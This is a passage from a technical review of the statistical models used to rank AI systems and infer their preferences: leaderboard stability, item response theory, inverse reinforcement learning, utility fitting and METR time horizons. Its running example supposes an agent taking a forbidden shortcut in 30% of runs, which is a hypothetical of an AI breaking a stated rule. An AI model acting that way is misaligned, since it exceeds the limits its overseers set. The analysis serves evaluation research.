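There are plenty of votes on language models, but Elo2k still did no better than Elo, because its best possible fit was barely better than Elo's. The votes therefore do depart from the Bradley–Terry model, but only slightly, at least on average over the pairs that users saw. This is good evidence that Elo predicts the next vote well, but weaker evidence that its ranking is right, since a small average error may hide large errors for a few pairs, as in the cyclic example. In Tang and colleagues' simulations, methods that predicted better also put more pairs of players in the right order, but those simulations contained no cycles.

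### One ability for every question

Item response models assume that systems keep the same order across tasks, rather than across opponents. Yao, Jarvis and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *JE-IRT*, using 112 language models' answers to questions from ten benchmarks. They fitted a model that gave each question a difficulty and a discrimination, which could be negative. For many of the 3,000 test questions, the discrimination was zero or negative, which means that more able systems did no better on them, or did worse. They conclude that a single ability can't order these systems.

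They give two further arguments, which are weaker. The first is that the fitted model predicted that nearly all systems would agree on 42.5% of the questions, but they agreed on only 2.7%. But suppose every system has an 80% chance of answering some question correctly. The best prediction is "correct" for all of them, and about a fifth will still get it wrong, so predictions should be more unanimous than answers even if the model is true. If the fitted probabilities were close to 0 or 1 on questions that divided the systems, the fault is more likely in the fitting than in the model, because at the maximum of the likelihood the probabilities for a question have to add up to the number of systems that answered it correctly.

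They also argue that stronger systems often miss questions that weaker ones solve. This rules out a strict order in which a stronger system solves every question a weaker one does, but the item response model only gives each system a probability of solving each question. If one system has an 80% chance on every question and another has 70%, and their errors are independent, the stronger one will miss about 20% of the questions that the weaker one solves.

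The negative discriminations are harder to dismiss, although some may reflect faulty questions. When the answer key is wrong, more capable systems are more likely to be marked wrong. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for this pattern in the answers of 114 AI systems on seven benchmarks and flagged 874 of 19,164 questions. An AI system that combined the opinions of several strong systems judged that 81% of the flagged questions had a wrong key or no single right answer, compared with 3% of the others. The 81% may be too high, because the method flags questions on which strong systems disagree with the key. Even if it is accurate, only a few per cent of all the questions would be faulty.

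How much a single ability leaves out is a more useful thing to know than whether it is exactly right. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared six structures on more than 4,000 entries from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which combines six benchmarks. They fitted each structure to many random selections of questions and tested it on held-out answers:

| Structure | RMSEA | Held-out AUC | Mean absolute error |
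|---|---|---|---|
| A separate, unrelated ability for each benchmark | 0.09 | **0.95** | 0.22 |
| One general ability | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| A general ability that acts through benchmark abilities | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Correlated benchmark abilities | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| A general ability plus unrelated benchmark abilities | 0.05 | **0.95** | **0.21** |
| A general ability plus correlated benchmark abilities | **0.04** | 0.77 | 0.32 |

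The structure with the best RMSEA was one of the two worst at predicting held-out answers, probably because it was flexible enough to fit chance patterns in the data. The fifth structure seems the best overall. The structure with one general ability does only a little worse, with an AUC of 0.90, so a single score captures much of the information in these benchmarks. It can still misrank two systems on a particular benchmark, because results there also depend on the specific ability.

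The size of an AI system also has a more consistent effect on general ability than on raw scores. Hardy and colleagues calculated how consistent the effect was across architectures, contributors and other groupings, on a scale from 0 to 1, and found 0.97 for general ability and 0.53 for raw scores. This supports using a general score to follow broad trends.

Some associations between questions remained under all six structures, so local independence failed in every case. The entries aren't independent either, because many are modified copies of the same few base systems. They therefore provide less evidence than the same number of independent entries would.

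### Changing the curve or adding information

An analyst also has to choose the link function, the curve that turns a score into a probability. The main alternative to the logistic curve is the normal curve, which gives the Thurstone–Mosteller model for comparisons and the "probit" version of the item response model. After rescaling, the two curves never differ by more than about one percentage point, so getting the same ranking from both is only weak evidence that the ranking is robust to the choice of link function. In the cyclic example, the normal curve also gives the ranking A, C, B.

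A larger change is to use information besides the answers. In *Latency-Response Theory Model*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined a probit item response model with the length of each system's written reasoning. They tested over 80 language models on four sets of mathematics problems, three of which had only 30 or 40 questions. Their model assumes that, across systems, ability is correlated with "speed", the tendency to write short reasoning. In their data, more able systems wrote longer reasoning.

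The two models ranked the systems differently, even though Xu and colleagues define ability the same way in both. Suppose the correlation between ability and speed is −0.6. A system whose speed is one standard deviation below average then has an expected ability 0.6 standard deviations above average before anyone looks at its answers. On a test of 30 questions, this difference can decide which of two systems with similar results ranks higher.

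Xu and colleagues report that their model predicts unseen answers better and gives more consistent rankings across data sets, which makes it attractive for estimating ability from few questions. But when it is used to compare two particular systems, one may gain rank by writing more without solving more problems. The correlation also describes the systems in the sample, and a new system trained to reason briefly might not follow it.

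### A few votes at the top

Small changes to the data can also alter a ranking. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examines how few votes must be removed to change the leader. The method approximates each vote's influence on the gap between two systems, removes the most influential votes and refits the Bradley–Terry model exactly. In an older set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two votes swapped the top two systems, both versions of GPT-4.

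In both votes, the version in second place had lost to a system ranked below 40th. These votes had so much influence because the likelihood equations weight each vote by the difference between the result and the prediction. A loss by a system with a predicted 95% chance of winning therefore has almost twice the weight of a loss to an equal opponent.

The finding describes the worst possible choice of two votes, and the two systems were almost tied, so it is less alarming than it sounds. For a system with 4,000 votes and even chances, luck alone changes the number of wins by about 32 in either direction, so no evaluator should have relied on a lead that two votes could reverse.

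Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes (2.7%) to change the top-ranked system on MT-bench, a set of 80 designed questions with expert judges. They suggest that the better questions and judges made the ranking more robust. Wider gaps between the systems may also explain the robustness, since MT-bench had only six systems and their results show that a ranking's sensitivity to removed votes depends on the gap.

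*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extended the method to adding and reversing votes, and applied it to seven data sets. In the older Arena data, reversing three votes changed the leader. A stricter criterion required the lower-ranked system's confidence interval to end up entirely above its rival's. Meeting it took 13 times as many changes on average, though in some data sets this was still within the limit of 5% of the votes. Randomly changing up to 30 votes barely affected the overall order.

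These studies change only a few votes. *DashArena* (2026), a test of how well AI systems build interactive data displays, runs broader checks. It ranks eight systems using 3,325 preferences from an AI judge across 120 tasks. The Bradley–Terry model, the Thurstone–Mosteller model and the average win rate all gave the same order. When the researchers left out one topic at a time, no system moved by more than two places.

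They also repeated the ranking on random subsets of the tasks and measured agreement with the full ranking using Kendall's τ. This is 1 when two rankings are identical, and here it falls by 0.071 for each pair of systems in reverse order. The average τ was 0.81 with 25 tasks and 0.945 with 100. All 300 subsets of 100 tasks had the same leader and the same top three. Some agreement was inevitable because each of those subsets contained five-sixths of the tasks, so a fresh set of 100 tasks would be a harder test. The systems in the middle of the ranking were too close for small samples to order them reliably.

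### Which ranks to rely on

An evaluator who has to choose between two systems should look first at their direct comparisons. In the cyclic example, C won 70 of its 100 comparisons with A, and the 95% Wilson interval for its win rate is 60% to 78%. The Bradley–Terry fit puts that rate at 42%, but the direct comparisons are much better evidence. Bradley–Terry scores are most useful when direct comparisons are scarce, but that is also when the evaluator depends most on the Bradley–Terry model.

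For a longer list, the safest design compares every pair equally often on a stated mix of prompts. The ranking then orders systems by their average win rate against these opponents on these prompts, a meaning that doesn't depend on the model. The number of comparisons grows quickly, since 129 systems make 8,256 pairs. If the evaluator can't run them all, she can at least directly compare the systems whose order could affect a decision, and publish the win rate and number of comparisons for each pair.

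She can also leave out one opponent at a time and refit the model. Without B, the cyclic example has only the comparisons between A and C, and C moves ahead of A. Without player 4 or player 5 in Tang and colleagues' example, nothing connects players 2 and 3, so the model can't rank one above the other. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that removing an influential system from real data can reorder much of the list, so this check is sensible whenever a leaderboard retires old systems.

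A large gap in scores is trustworthy if the two systems have often been compared directly or share many opponents, and if their order stays the same after these removals and under a model with more than one ability. Even then, the gap supports only the claim that one system is better on average, not that it is better on every kind of task. The order of neighbouring systems with overlapping intervals deserves little weight, as does a predicted win rate for two systems that have never been compared directly.

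## Inferring preferences and goals from choices

Evaluators can use the same curves that rank AI systems by their wins to rank outcomes by how often one system chooses them. They then call the fitted score a "utility" and interpret it as a preference. This interpretation requires an assumption about how preferences produce choices, and a different assumption can reverse the conclusion.

On half of the prompts in the running example, the agent takes the forbidden shortcut in 30% of runs. This rate fits at least three accounts of what it prefers:

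| Assumption about the agent | What the 30% rate then implies |
|---|---|
| It always takes the best option | The shortcut and the permitted route are equally good to it |
| It takes better options more often | It prefers the permitted route |
| It overlooks the ban in 30% of runs and otherwise obeys | It puts obeying the rule first whenever it notices the rule |

### Rules that link choices to preferences

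Researchers use inverse reinforcement learning to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. They represent the goals as a reward function R, which assigns numbers to actions and their results, and the behaviour as a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) lists the three rules researchers most often use to connect R and the policy.

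Under **optimality**, the agent takes only the actions with the highest value. Under **Boltzmann choice**, it takes better actions more often:

P(action a in situation s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′))

The sum runs over all available actions a′. Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a and then acts as well as possible, with each step of delay shrinking a reward by a discount factor γ. When β is 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches optimality. For a single choice between two outcomes, the formula reduces to the logistic curve:

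P(x over y) = logistic(β · (utility of x − utility of y))

With β = 1, a shortcut rate of 30% means the shortcut is worth 0.85 less to the agent than the permitted route, and a rate of 2% means it is worth 3.89 less.

Under **maximum causal entropy**, the agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for randomness, equal to a weight α times the entropy (a measure of randomness) of its choice at each step. In a single choice this gives the same probabilities as the Boltzmann rule with β = 1/α, but the two differ over several steps. Suppose one action leads to an outcome worth 1, and another leads to a choice among ten outcomes worth 0.9 each. With α = 1 and no discounting, having ten options adds log 10, or 2.3, to the value of the second action, so the agent takes it about 90% of the time. An evaluator who assumed Boltzmann choice with β = 1 would conclude that the ten outcomes are each worth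 2.2 more than the single one, although they are worth 0.1 less.

### Opposite goals behind the same behaviour

One might hope to learn the rule from the behaviour as well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this is impossible without further assumptions. They call whatever turns a reward function into a policy a planner, and it includes all of the agent's mistakes and biases. An observer sees only the policy that results:

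planner(R) = policy

They assume that the observer already knows the policy perfectly, so further observation can't help. Even then, for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. All of the following pairs produce the same behaviour:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Maximises reward | R |
| Minimises reward | −R |
| Ignores reward and always behaves as observed | Zero for everything |
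| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action the agent takes, 0 for all others |

The Boltzmann formula illustrates the first two rows. An agent that chooses x over y 80% of the time may prefer x by 1.39 units of utility and have a β of 1, or prefer y by the same amount and have a β of −1.

Armstrong and Mindermann's less obvious claim is that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Any pair lets you calculate the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The pairs in the last two rows of the table need little more than a description of the policy, so they are among the simplest explanations. Adding two minus signs to a sensible explanation barely lengthens it. A realistic account of someone's goals and biases takes longer to write down.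 The argument depends on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the realistic account is short. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and describe their main propositions as semi-formal.

They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about the reward or the planner, which observation can't supply. Evaluators of AI systems make such assumptions all the time. When a coding agent repairs software, for example, almost everyone would accept that it wants to repair it, not that it wants to break it and fails through incompetence. The argument matters more where both kinds of explanation are plausible, as with the shortcut. Even after stating the ban more clearly, an evaluator has to assume that the agent understands clear instructions before she can draw a conclusion about its preferences.

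### How wrong a rule can be

If an observer has to assume a rule, and the rule is almost certainly wrong, it helps to know which errors do no harm. Skalse and Abate answer this with a definition. Let f be the rule that the evaluator assumes and g the rule that the agent actually follows. With unlimited data, she settles on a reward function R₁ that explains the behaviour under her rule:

f(R₁) = g(R)

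Her rule f is robust to misspecification with g if every such R₁ is equivalent to the true R. The definition also requires that f and g differ, that f can produce every policy that g produces, and that f would lead to an equivalent reward function if it were correct.

"Equivalent" can mean that two reward functions have the same best policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order.

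| Assumed rule | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole order |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None, and even a correct rule doesn't reveal the order |
| Boltzmann | Any true rule that gives every action some chance and the best actions the highest chance | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Only a wrong α |

The Boltzmann rule is a much better default than optimality. An evaluator who assumes optimality has to treat every action the agent takes as one of its best options, and so mistakes an occasional slip for a preference.

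The difference between the two columns can matter in practice. Suppose an agent takes its favourite of three actions 80% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other two at random. Those two are asking for help and deleting a file, so it does each 10% of the time, even though it much prefers asking for help. An evaluator who assumes Boltzmann choice will correctly identify the agent's favourite action, but will wrongly conclude that it is indifferent between the other two. This mistake matters if she is worried about deleted files.

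Under any of the three rules, a wrong discount factor or a wrong belief about what each action leads to removes the guarantee that the inferred reward function has the same best policies as the true one. Suppose an agent is equally likely to choose a reward of 1 now or some outcome 60 steps later. The later outcome must be worth 1.8 if the discount factor is 0.99 per step, but 21.7 if it is 0.95.

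### Small errors in the rule

These first results only classify an inferred reward function as equivalent to the true one or not. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) instead measures how much the two differ, on a scale from 0 if they rank policies in the same order to 1 if they rank them in the opposite order.

They prove that an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor, or in the assumed effects of actions, rules out any guarantee that the inferred reward function is less than 0.5 from the true one. They describe reward functions 0.5 apart as nearly orthogonal, meaning that they have almost nothing in common. By their formula, orthogonal reward functions are 0.71 apart, so an inference that is off by 0.5 still contains some information, though not much. A wrong β or α remains harmless, because it doesn't change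 the order of policies.

They also consider small changes in the policy itself, such as those from estimating it from a limited number of runs. Under any rule that makes the policy vary continuously with the reward function, including Boltzmann choice and maximum causal entropy, two almost identical policies can come from reward functions that are almost 1 apart.

An evaluator can trust an inferred preference more when the agent chooses both options fairly often and clearly favours one of them. Under Boltzmann choice with β = 1, a utility gap of +0.02 gives a choice rate of 50.5% and a gap of −0.02 gives 49.5%. A change of one percentage point therefore reverses the inferred preference, although an ordinary error bar would show that the evaluator doesn't know which outcome the agent prefers. Rare actions are also a problem. If an agent takes one action once in a million runs and another once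 in a billion, their values differ by 6.9, but no feasible test could tell the two rates apart.

The theorems also concern the worst case over all reward functions an agent might have. Skalse and Abate suggest that considering only certain reward functions might avoid some of the negative results, provided that the true one is among them.

### Simulated choosers with known goals

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much worse inferences about people's preferences are, on average, when they assume the wrong rule for how people choose. They used simulated people because nobody knows a real person's reward function, and any attempt to infer it would rely on the assumptions under test. The simulated people had biases such as looking only a few steps ahead, overestimating their control over events, or caring more about losses than gains.

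The main experiment used 20 small random environments, each with 10 situations and two actions. An observer used Bayes' rule to infer which of 64 possible reward functions a chooser had. Chan and colleagues scored the observer by its log loss on the true reward function, where lower is better. An observer who ignores the behaviour and gives all 64 the same probability scores 4.16.

An observer who wrongly assumed Boltzmann choice could score worse than one who learned nothing. In one of the paper's examples, a short-sighted chooser walks to a nearby reward because it can't see a larger one further away. The observer assumes that the chooser considered both, and concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as good as the distant one, or better.

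The observer often did much better when it assumed the right type of bias, even if it got the strength wrong. It also did better than under the Boltzmann assumption when it recognised that the chooser was short-sighted but used the wrong formula for short-sightedness. These results are more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's theorems but compatible with them, because a rule can do well in most simulated environments and still have no guarantee in the worst one.

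Irrational behaviour can be more informative than rational behaviour if the observer knows the bias. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved in much the same way whatever their reward function, so the observer's log loss was 1.383, barely better than the 1.386 for guessing. Drivers who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if their reward function gave enough weight to speed, and the log loss fell to 0.690. Chan and colleagues did not test real people, and the environments were small. For AI evaluation, the most useful lesson is to identify the type of bias before estimating its exact size.

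### A preference created by option order

AI systems have at least one bias that evaluators can easily check. Suppose an evaluator asks a system to choose between outcomes A and B, and always lists A first. The system has no preference between them, but picks the first option 80% of the time. With β = 1, the fitted utility gap is

log(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.39

in favour of A. If she lists each outcome first in half of the runs, the system chooses A in 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50% of them, and the fitted gap is 0.

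The choices alone don't rule out that the system values picking whatever comes first. The evaluator rejects this because she assumes her question isn't about an option's place in a list. That assumption is sensible, but it is a normative one of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

Balancing the order removes the false preference, but it also shrinks real ones. Suppose that the true gap is 1 in favour of A and the pull towards the first option is again 1.39. The system then chooses A 92% of the time when A comes first and 40% of the time when it comes second. The pooled rate is 66%, which gives a gap of only 0.66. Fitting a separate term for position recovers the correct gap of 1:

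P(A) = logistic(gap + position effect) if A is first, logistic(gap − position effect) if A is second

Real systems can have biases at least this large. *GYROval* cites an experiment by Brucks and Toubia in which GPT-4 chose the option in one slot up to 91.67% of the time, which would produce a false gap of 2.4. The bias may come from the label "A" rather than the position, and researchers disagree about which matters more. Swapping the two outcomes while leaving the labels in place balances both effects.

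Repeating a comparison in the same order does not reveal whether the order affects the choice. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a set of replications of political science studies, 493 repeated comparisons gave the same winner 98.6% of the time. Reversing the order changed the winner in 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in another. The system favoured the second statement in the first study but had almost no average bias in the other, so an evaluator shouldn't correct for order bias using an estimate from a different set of questions. In this case, order had little effect on the scores, which had a correlation of 0.982 between the two orders.

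### Utilities fitted to language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, claim that large language models have coherent value systems. They gave 23 AI systems pairs drawn from 500 described outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked which the system would prefer. They asked in both orders and pooled the answers. Their model gives each outcome a normally distributed utility with its own mean μ and variance σ²:

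P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ is the normal curve, so this is a version of the Thurstone–Mosteller model in which some outcomes have noisier utilities than others.

The fitted utilities predicted choices more accurately for larger systems. In the largest, fewer than 1% of triples formed preference cycles, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. This is good evidence that the choices are orderly but weaker evidence of values, since a system that always chose the more cheerfully worded outcome would also have few cycles. So would the indifferent system that favours the first option, if the evaluator always presented the outcomes in the order of one master list. Mazeika and colleagues avoided that error by swapping the order.

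Their accuracy measure is also lenient. It treats a prediction as correct if the fitted utilities favour the option the system chose more often, so a predicted rate of 95% counts as correct when the true rate is 55%.

Some of the other tests are harder to pass. If a system maximises expected utility, its utility for a lottery should equal the average utility of the prizes, weighted by their probabilities. The difference between the two shrank as systems got larger. In 20 scenarios with two starting points and two possible endings, larger systems also tended to value the starting points according to the endings they were likely to lead to. This pattern disappeared with unrealistic probabilities, so the model's flexibility alone does not explain the good fit.

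Mazeika and colleagues compared models of how AI systems value delayed rewards, using choices between $1,000 now and other sums up to five years later. A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's choices closely, while an exponential curve fitted them poorly. The two curves can differ greatly at long delays. If $1,000 in one month is worth $909 now, an exponential curve values $1,000 in five years at about $3, and a hyperbolic curve values it at $143. The three standard rules of inverse reinforcement learning assume exponential discounting, so an evaluator who applied them to GPT-4o would probably misjudge how much it values distant outcomes. However, the main analysis left out systems without consistent discount curves, so the result doesn't describe every system they tested.

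Their most striking claim is that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They did not get this figure from a direct question about ten lives and one. For each country, they fitted a curve to the utility of saving N lives,

utility = a · log N + b

and calculated the numbers of lives at which two countries' utilities are equal. Because of the logarithm, small errors in utility become large errors in the exchange rate. If a is 0.5 for both countries, a rate of ten to one corresponds to a difference of 1.15 in b, and an error of 0.35 in that difference would double or halve the rate.

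The ranking of countries also depends on forcing the system to choose. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison with and without a neutral answer. GPT-4o ranked the countries when it had to take a side, but consistently valued lives equally when it could choose "neutral". The paper concludes that such preferences are largely products of the question format. But the system may instead have slight leanings that show only when it can't express indifference. Those leanings would matter if it had to allocate scarce medicine, but hardly at all if it could decline to rank patients. Evaluators should therefore offer the system the same choices it will have in use.

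### Testing the "as if" defence

Many economists would say that inferring preferences from a system's choices doesn't require it to have real ones. *AI Behavioral Science* (2026), a research agenda by social and computer scientists, proposes estimating the objective that an AI system acts "as if" it is maximising, without claiming to describe how it makes decisions. The estimated objective summarises the system's behaviour in the contexts tested, and people can check whether it predicts behaviour in others.

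This defence avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem for someone who only wants to predict the agent, because a maximiser of R and a minimiser of −R do the same things. It doesn't help someone who wants another system to maximise the inferred reward function, because if the sign is wrong, that system will minimise what the agent is trying to maximise.

Under this defence, the utility is also only as good as its predictions, so the evaluator has to decide which predictions to test. An easy test can mislead, as it does for the indifferent system with the 80% position bias. If A always comes first, the fitted utility predicts held-out choices as well as any model could, with an average log score of 0.50. When B comes first, the same utility scores 1.33, far worse than the 0.69 from predicting 50/50 every time.

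Mazeika and colleagues tested their utilities on open questions, such as which painting from a museum a system would save from a fire. The largest systems named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time, so the result doesn't depend entirely on the two-option format. But in both formats the system states what it would choose, and a simple rule, such as naming the most famous painting, might predict the answers just as well.

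Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tried a more demanding test. They fitted utilities to seven AI systems' choices among religions, animal species, countries and policies, and the utilities predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94.4%. They then asked each system to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. If the utilities motivated the systems, the systems should have written better entries when the promised outcome was one they ranked highly.

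| Comparison | Share of decided comparisons won by the first condition |
|---|---|
| High-utility outcome against low-utility outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a strong effort against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

A panel of three AI judges compared the texts without knowing which condition each came from. The 95% interval for the high-utility outcomes was 48.7% to 53.6%, and no combination of system and task showed a clear benefit. The effort instruction improved the texts in 25 of 28 combinations, so the systems had room to improve and the judges could detect improvement.

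This is strong evidence against using these utilities to predict effort, but it doesn't show that the systems are indifferent to consequences. In three of the four subject areas, both outcomes involved saving lives, so the difference in stakes may have been too small to matter. The systems did write worse when winning would fund something harmful, but that may be because they were trained to avoid helping with harm, not because they weighed the outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman also cite work by Slama and colleagues, who found that measured preferences matched AI systems' donation advice and refusal patterns but had mixed or no effects on task performance. The utilities seem to predict other expressions of approval better than how hard a system works.

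*AI Behavioral Science* recommends publishing a "sensitivity profile" with any preference or goal inferred from choices, showing how much the result changes across wordings and formats. It also warns that one system may have several modes of behaviour, each with its own apparent objective. An average over many wordings could then describe none of these modes, so the profile should include the result for each wording.

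In the running example, the evaluator could vary how much time the shortcut saves to test whether the agent trades obedience against time. Suppose that, on the high-rate prompts, each extra minute saved adds 0.1 to the value of the shortcut. Under Boltzmann choice, saving ten more minutes would raise the shortcut rate from 30% to 54%. If the agent instead overlooks the ban in 30% of runs and obeys it in the rest, the rate would stay at 30%.

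## METR's time horizons refitted under different models

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, publishes the task-by-task results behind its time horizons, so others can refit the horizons under different assumptions. People use these horizons to compare new AI systems, to track progress over several years and to forecast when AI will be able to do month-long projects. An error in the statistical model can be harmless for one of these uses and serious for another.

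### From success rates to a horizon

METR's current suite, which METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and none takes more than 30 hours. A task's length t is the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it, or an estimate if METR has no usable times. METR runs each AI system several times on every task and fits

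success probability = logistic(β(log h − log t))

This is an item response curve that uses the logarithm of the task's length as a proxy for its difficulty. The fitted h is the system's 50% time horizon, since the probability of success is 50% when t equals h. Each system has its own slope β, which sets how quickly that probability falls as tasks get longer.

The same curve gives the 80% horizon. A probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and the odds under this model are (h/t)^β, so

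80% horizon = h · (1/4)^(1/β)

With a 50% horizon of h = 12 hours, a slope of 0.6 gives an 80% horizon of 1.2 hours and a slope of 1.0 gives 3 hours. Two systems with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a lot in the length of tasks a user could rely on them to complete.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and a slope close to 0.6. METR's 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the interval is this wide because the suite has few very long tasks and the system can already do many of them. METR calculates such intervals by resampling task families, then tasks, then attempts. This accounts for chance in which tasks ended up in the suite, but it takes the logistic curve and the task lengths as given.

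### Failures on very short tasks

The most thorough check of the curve is METR's own *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (Barry, 2026). It starts from a mistake that METR had just corrected. The fitting software had subtracted a penalty proportional to β² from the log-likelihood, which made every curve too flat. Removing the penalty in March 2026 lowered the 50% horizons of recent AI systems by up to 20%, but raised those of weak systems. It also generally raised 80% horizons.

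The logistic curve has a related problem even without the penalty. With a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 1, it predicts that an AI system will fail a one-minute task 0.14% of the time. Real systems occasionally fail such tasks for reasons that have little to do with length. Each failure lowers the log-likelihood by 6.6 nats, but by only 4.0 if the slope is 0.6, because the predicted failure rate rises to 1.9%. A few such failures can therefore flatten the whole curve.

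To see how much this matters, Barry changed the data for Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

The horizon falls because the slope rises from about 0.6 to about 0.95. Both curves put the success rate on 5-hour tasks at around 63%, where there are data to constrain them. Beyond that, the flatter curve drops to 50% at 12 hours and the steeper one at 9 hours. Since the suite contains no tasks longer than 30 hours, there are few results from longer tasks to correct the flatter curve.

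### Other curves and other selections of tasks

Barry tried several ways to make the fit less sensitive to easy failures:

| Alternative | What it changes |
|---|---|
| One slope for all AI systems | A few failures can no longer flatten one system's curve |
| Reliability ceiling | Multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995 |
| Beta-binomial with a ceiling | Also lets success rates vary between tasks of equal length |
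| Cauchy curve | Approaches 100% much more slowly: where a logistic curve predicts 0.14% failures, it predicts 4.8% |
| Weibull curve | Treats a failure like a death in survival analysis |
| Least squares | Penalises a confident wrong prediction less than likelihood does |
| Splines and local averages | Don't impose a single formula |

For Opus 4.6, the reasonable alternatives differ by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. Most of them lower the 50% horizon and raise the 80% horizon. The horizons of other AI systems generally change less, because they are further from the lengths of the longest tasks.

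He compared the alternatives by how well they predicted whole families of tasks left out of the fit, since tasks in one family can be nearly the same. The model with a common slope predicted best on both squared error and the log score, so estimating a separate slope for every system seems to add more noise than information. Several other models, including the original logistic model, scored about the same as each other, so the scores hardly help to choose among the rest.

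The choice of tasks mattered more for Opus 4.6 than the choice of curve. About 15% of the suite is public, so AI systems could have seen those tasks in training. When Barry used only the private tasks, most systems' 50% horizons changed by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the fall came from removing RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86–100% of attempts at four of them, compared with 0–50% for its predecessor.

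Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the system had memorised them. Barry thinks the high scores are probably genuine, since Opus 4.6 is generally good at this type of optimisation problem. If so, the original figure isn't contaminated. But a few tasks at which one system happens to excel can still add several hours to its horizon, and an evaluator who chose different tasks would have reported a different number.

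### Errors in the human times

The model also treats each task's length as exactly known. Barry estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of the expert estimates within a factor of 4. The errors are worst for tasks about as long as the frontier systems' time horizons. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more.

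Random errors in task lengths don't cancel out, because the longest recorded times tend to be overestimates. A system that solves those tasks therefore gets too much credit. Capping task lengths at 8 hours, a simple test of this effect, lowers the 50% horizons of recent systems by 10–15%.

A second method, SIMEX, adds more noise to the task lengths, refits the model many times, and extends the resulting trend backwards to estimate what noiseless data would give. The table below gives the figures for Opus 4.6 in hours. The first column is back-calculated from the percentage changes Barry reports.

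| Model | All tasks, unadjusted | All tasks, adjusted for noise | Private tasks, adjusted for noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original logistic | 12.0 | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| Logistic with a ceiling | 11.2 | 7.1 | 5.2 |
| Logistic with a common slope | 8.4 | 7.9 | 5.6 |
| Weibull | 11.2 | 6.8 | 5.2 |

The adjusted figures differ much less across models than the unadjusted ones. The adjustment hardly changes the estimate from the common-slope model, which also predicted best. These results make 7 or 8 hours more believable than 12, at least for the full suite. But SIMEX extrapolates to a noise level nobody has observed, and Barry warns against relying on the exact results. In his simulations, adding about as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

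He concludes that reasonable choices generally give estimates inside METR's confidence intervals, and that task selection creates more uncertainty than the analysis does. The table supports this, since only two of the figures fall below 5.3 hours, both slightly. But an estimate can lie inside the interval and still be biased. Most of his corrections lower the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6, so someone who needs a single number should probably pick one below 12 hours.

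Other corrections raise the horizons. METR ignores failed human attempts, although a failure after six hours suggests that the task takes longer than six hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including these failures raised horizons by 28–47%. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), Kwa, a main author of METR's original article, defends leaving them out on the grounds that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. He adds that using the arithmetic mean of the successful times instead of the geometric mean would raise the average by about 25%.

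Conventions like these matter less for the trend than for individual horizons. If every task were really twice as long as recorded, every horizon would double, and the time between doublings would stay the same. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. The doubling time could still change by that much if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, because it would then have underestimated the lengths of those tasks in particular. The public data don't allow a test of this.

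### A definition that doesn't need the logistic curve

All of these refits assume that there is something for the different curves to estimate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, supply a definition. For one AI system, let p(t) be its average success rate over all tasks of length t in some population of tasks. The q-horizon is then the length at which that average equals q:

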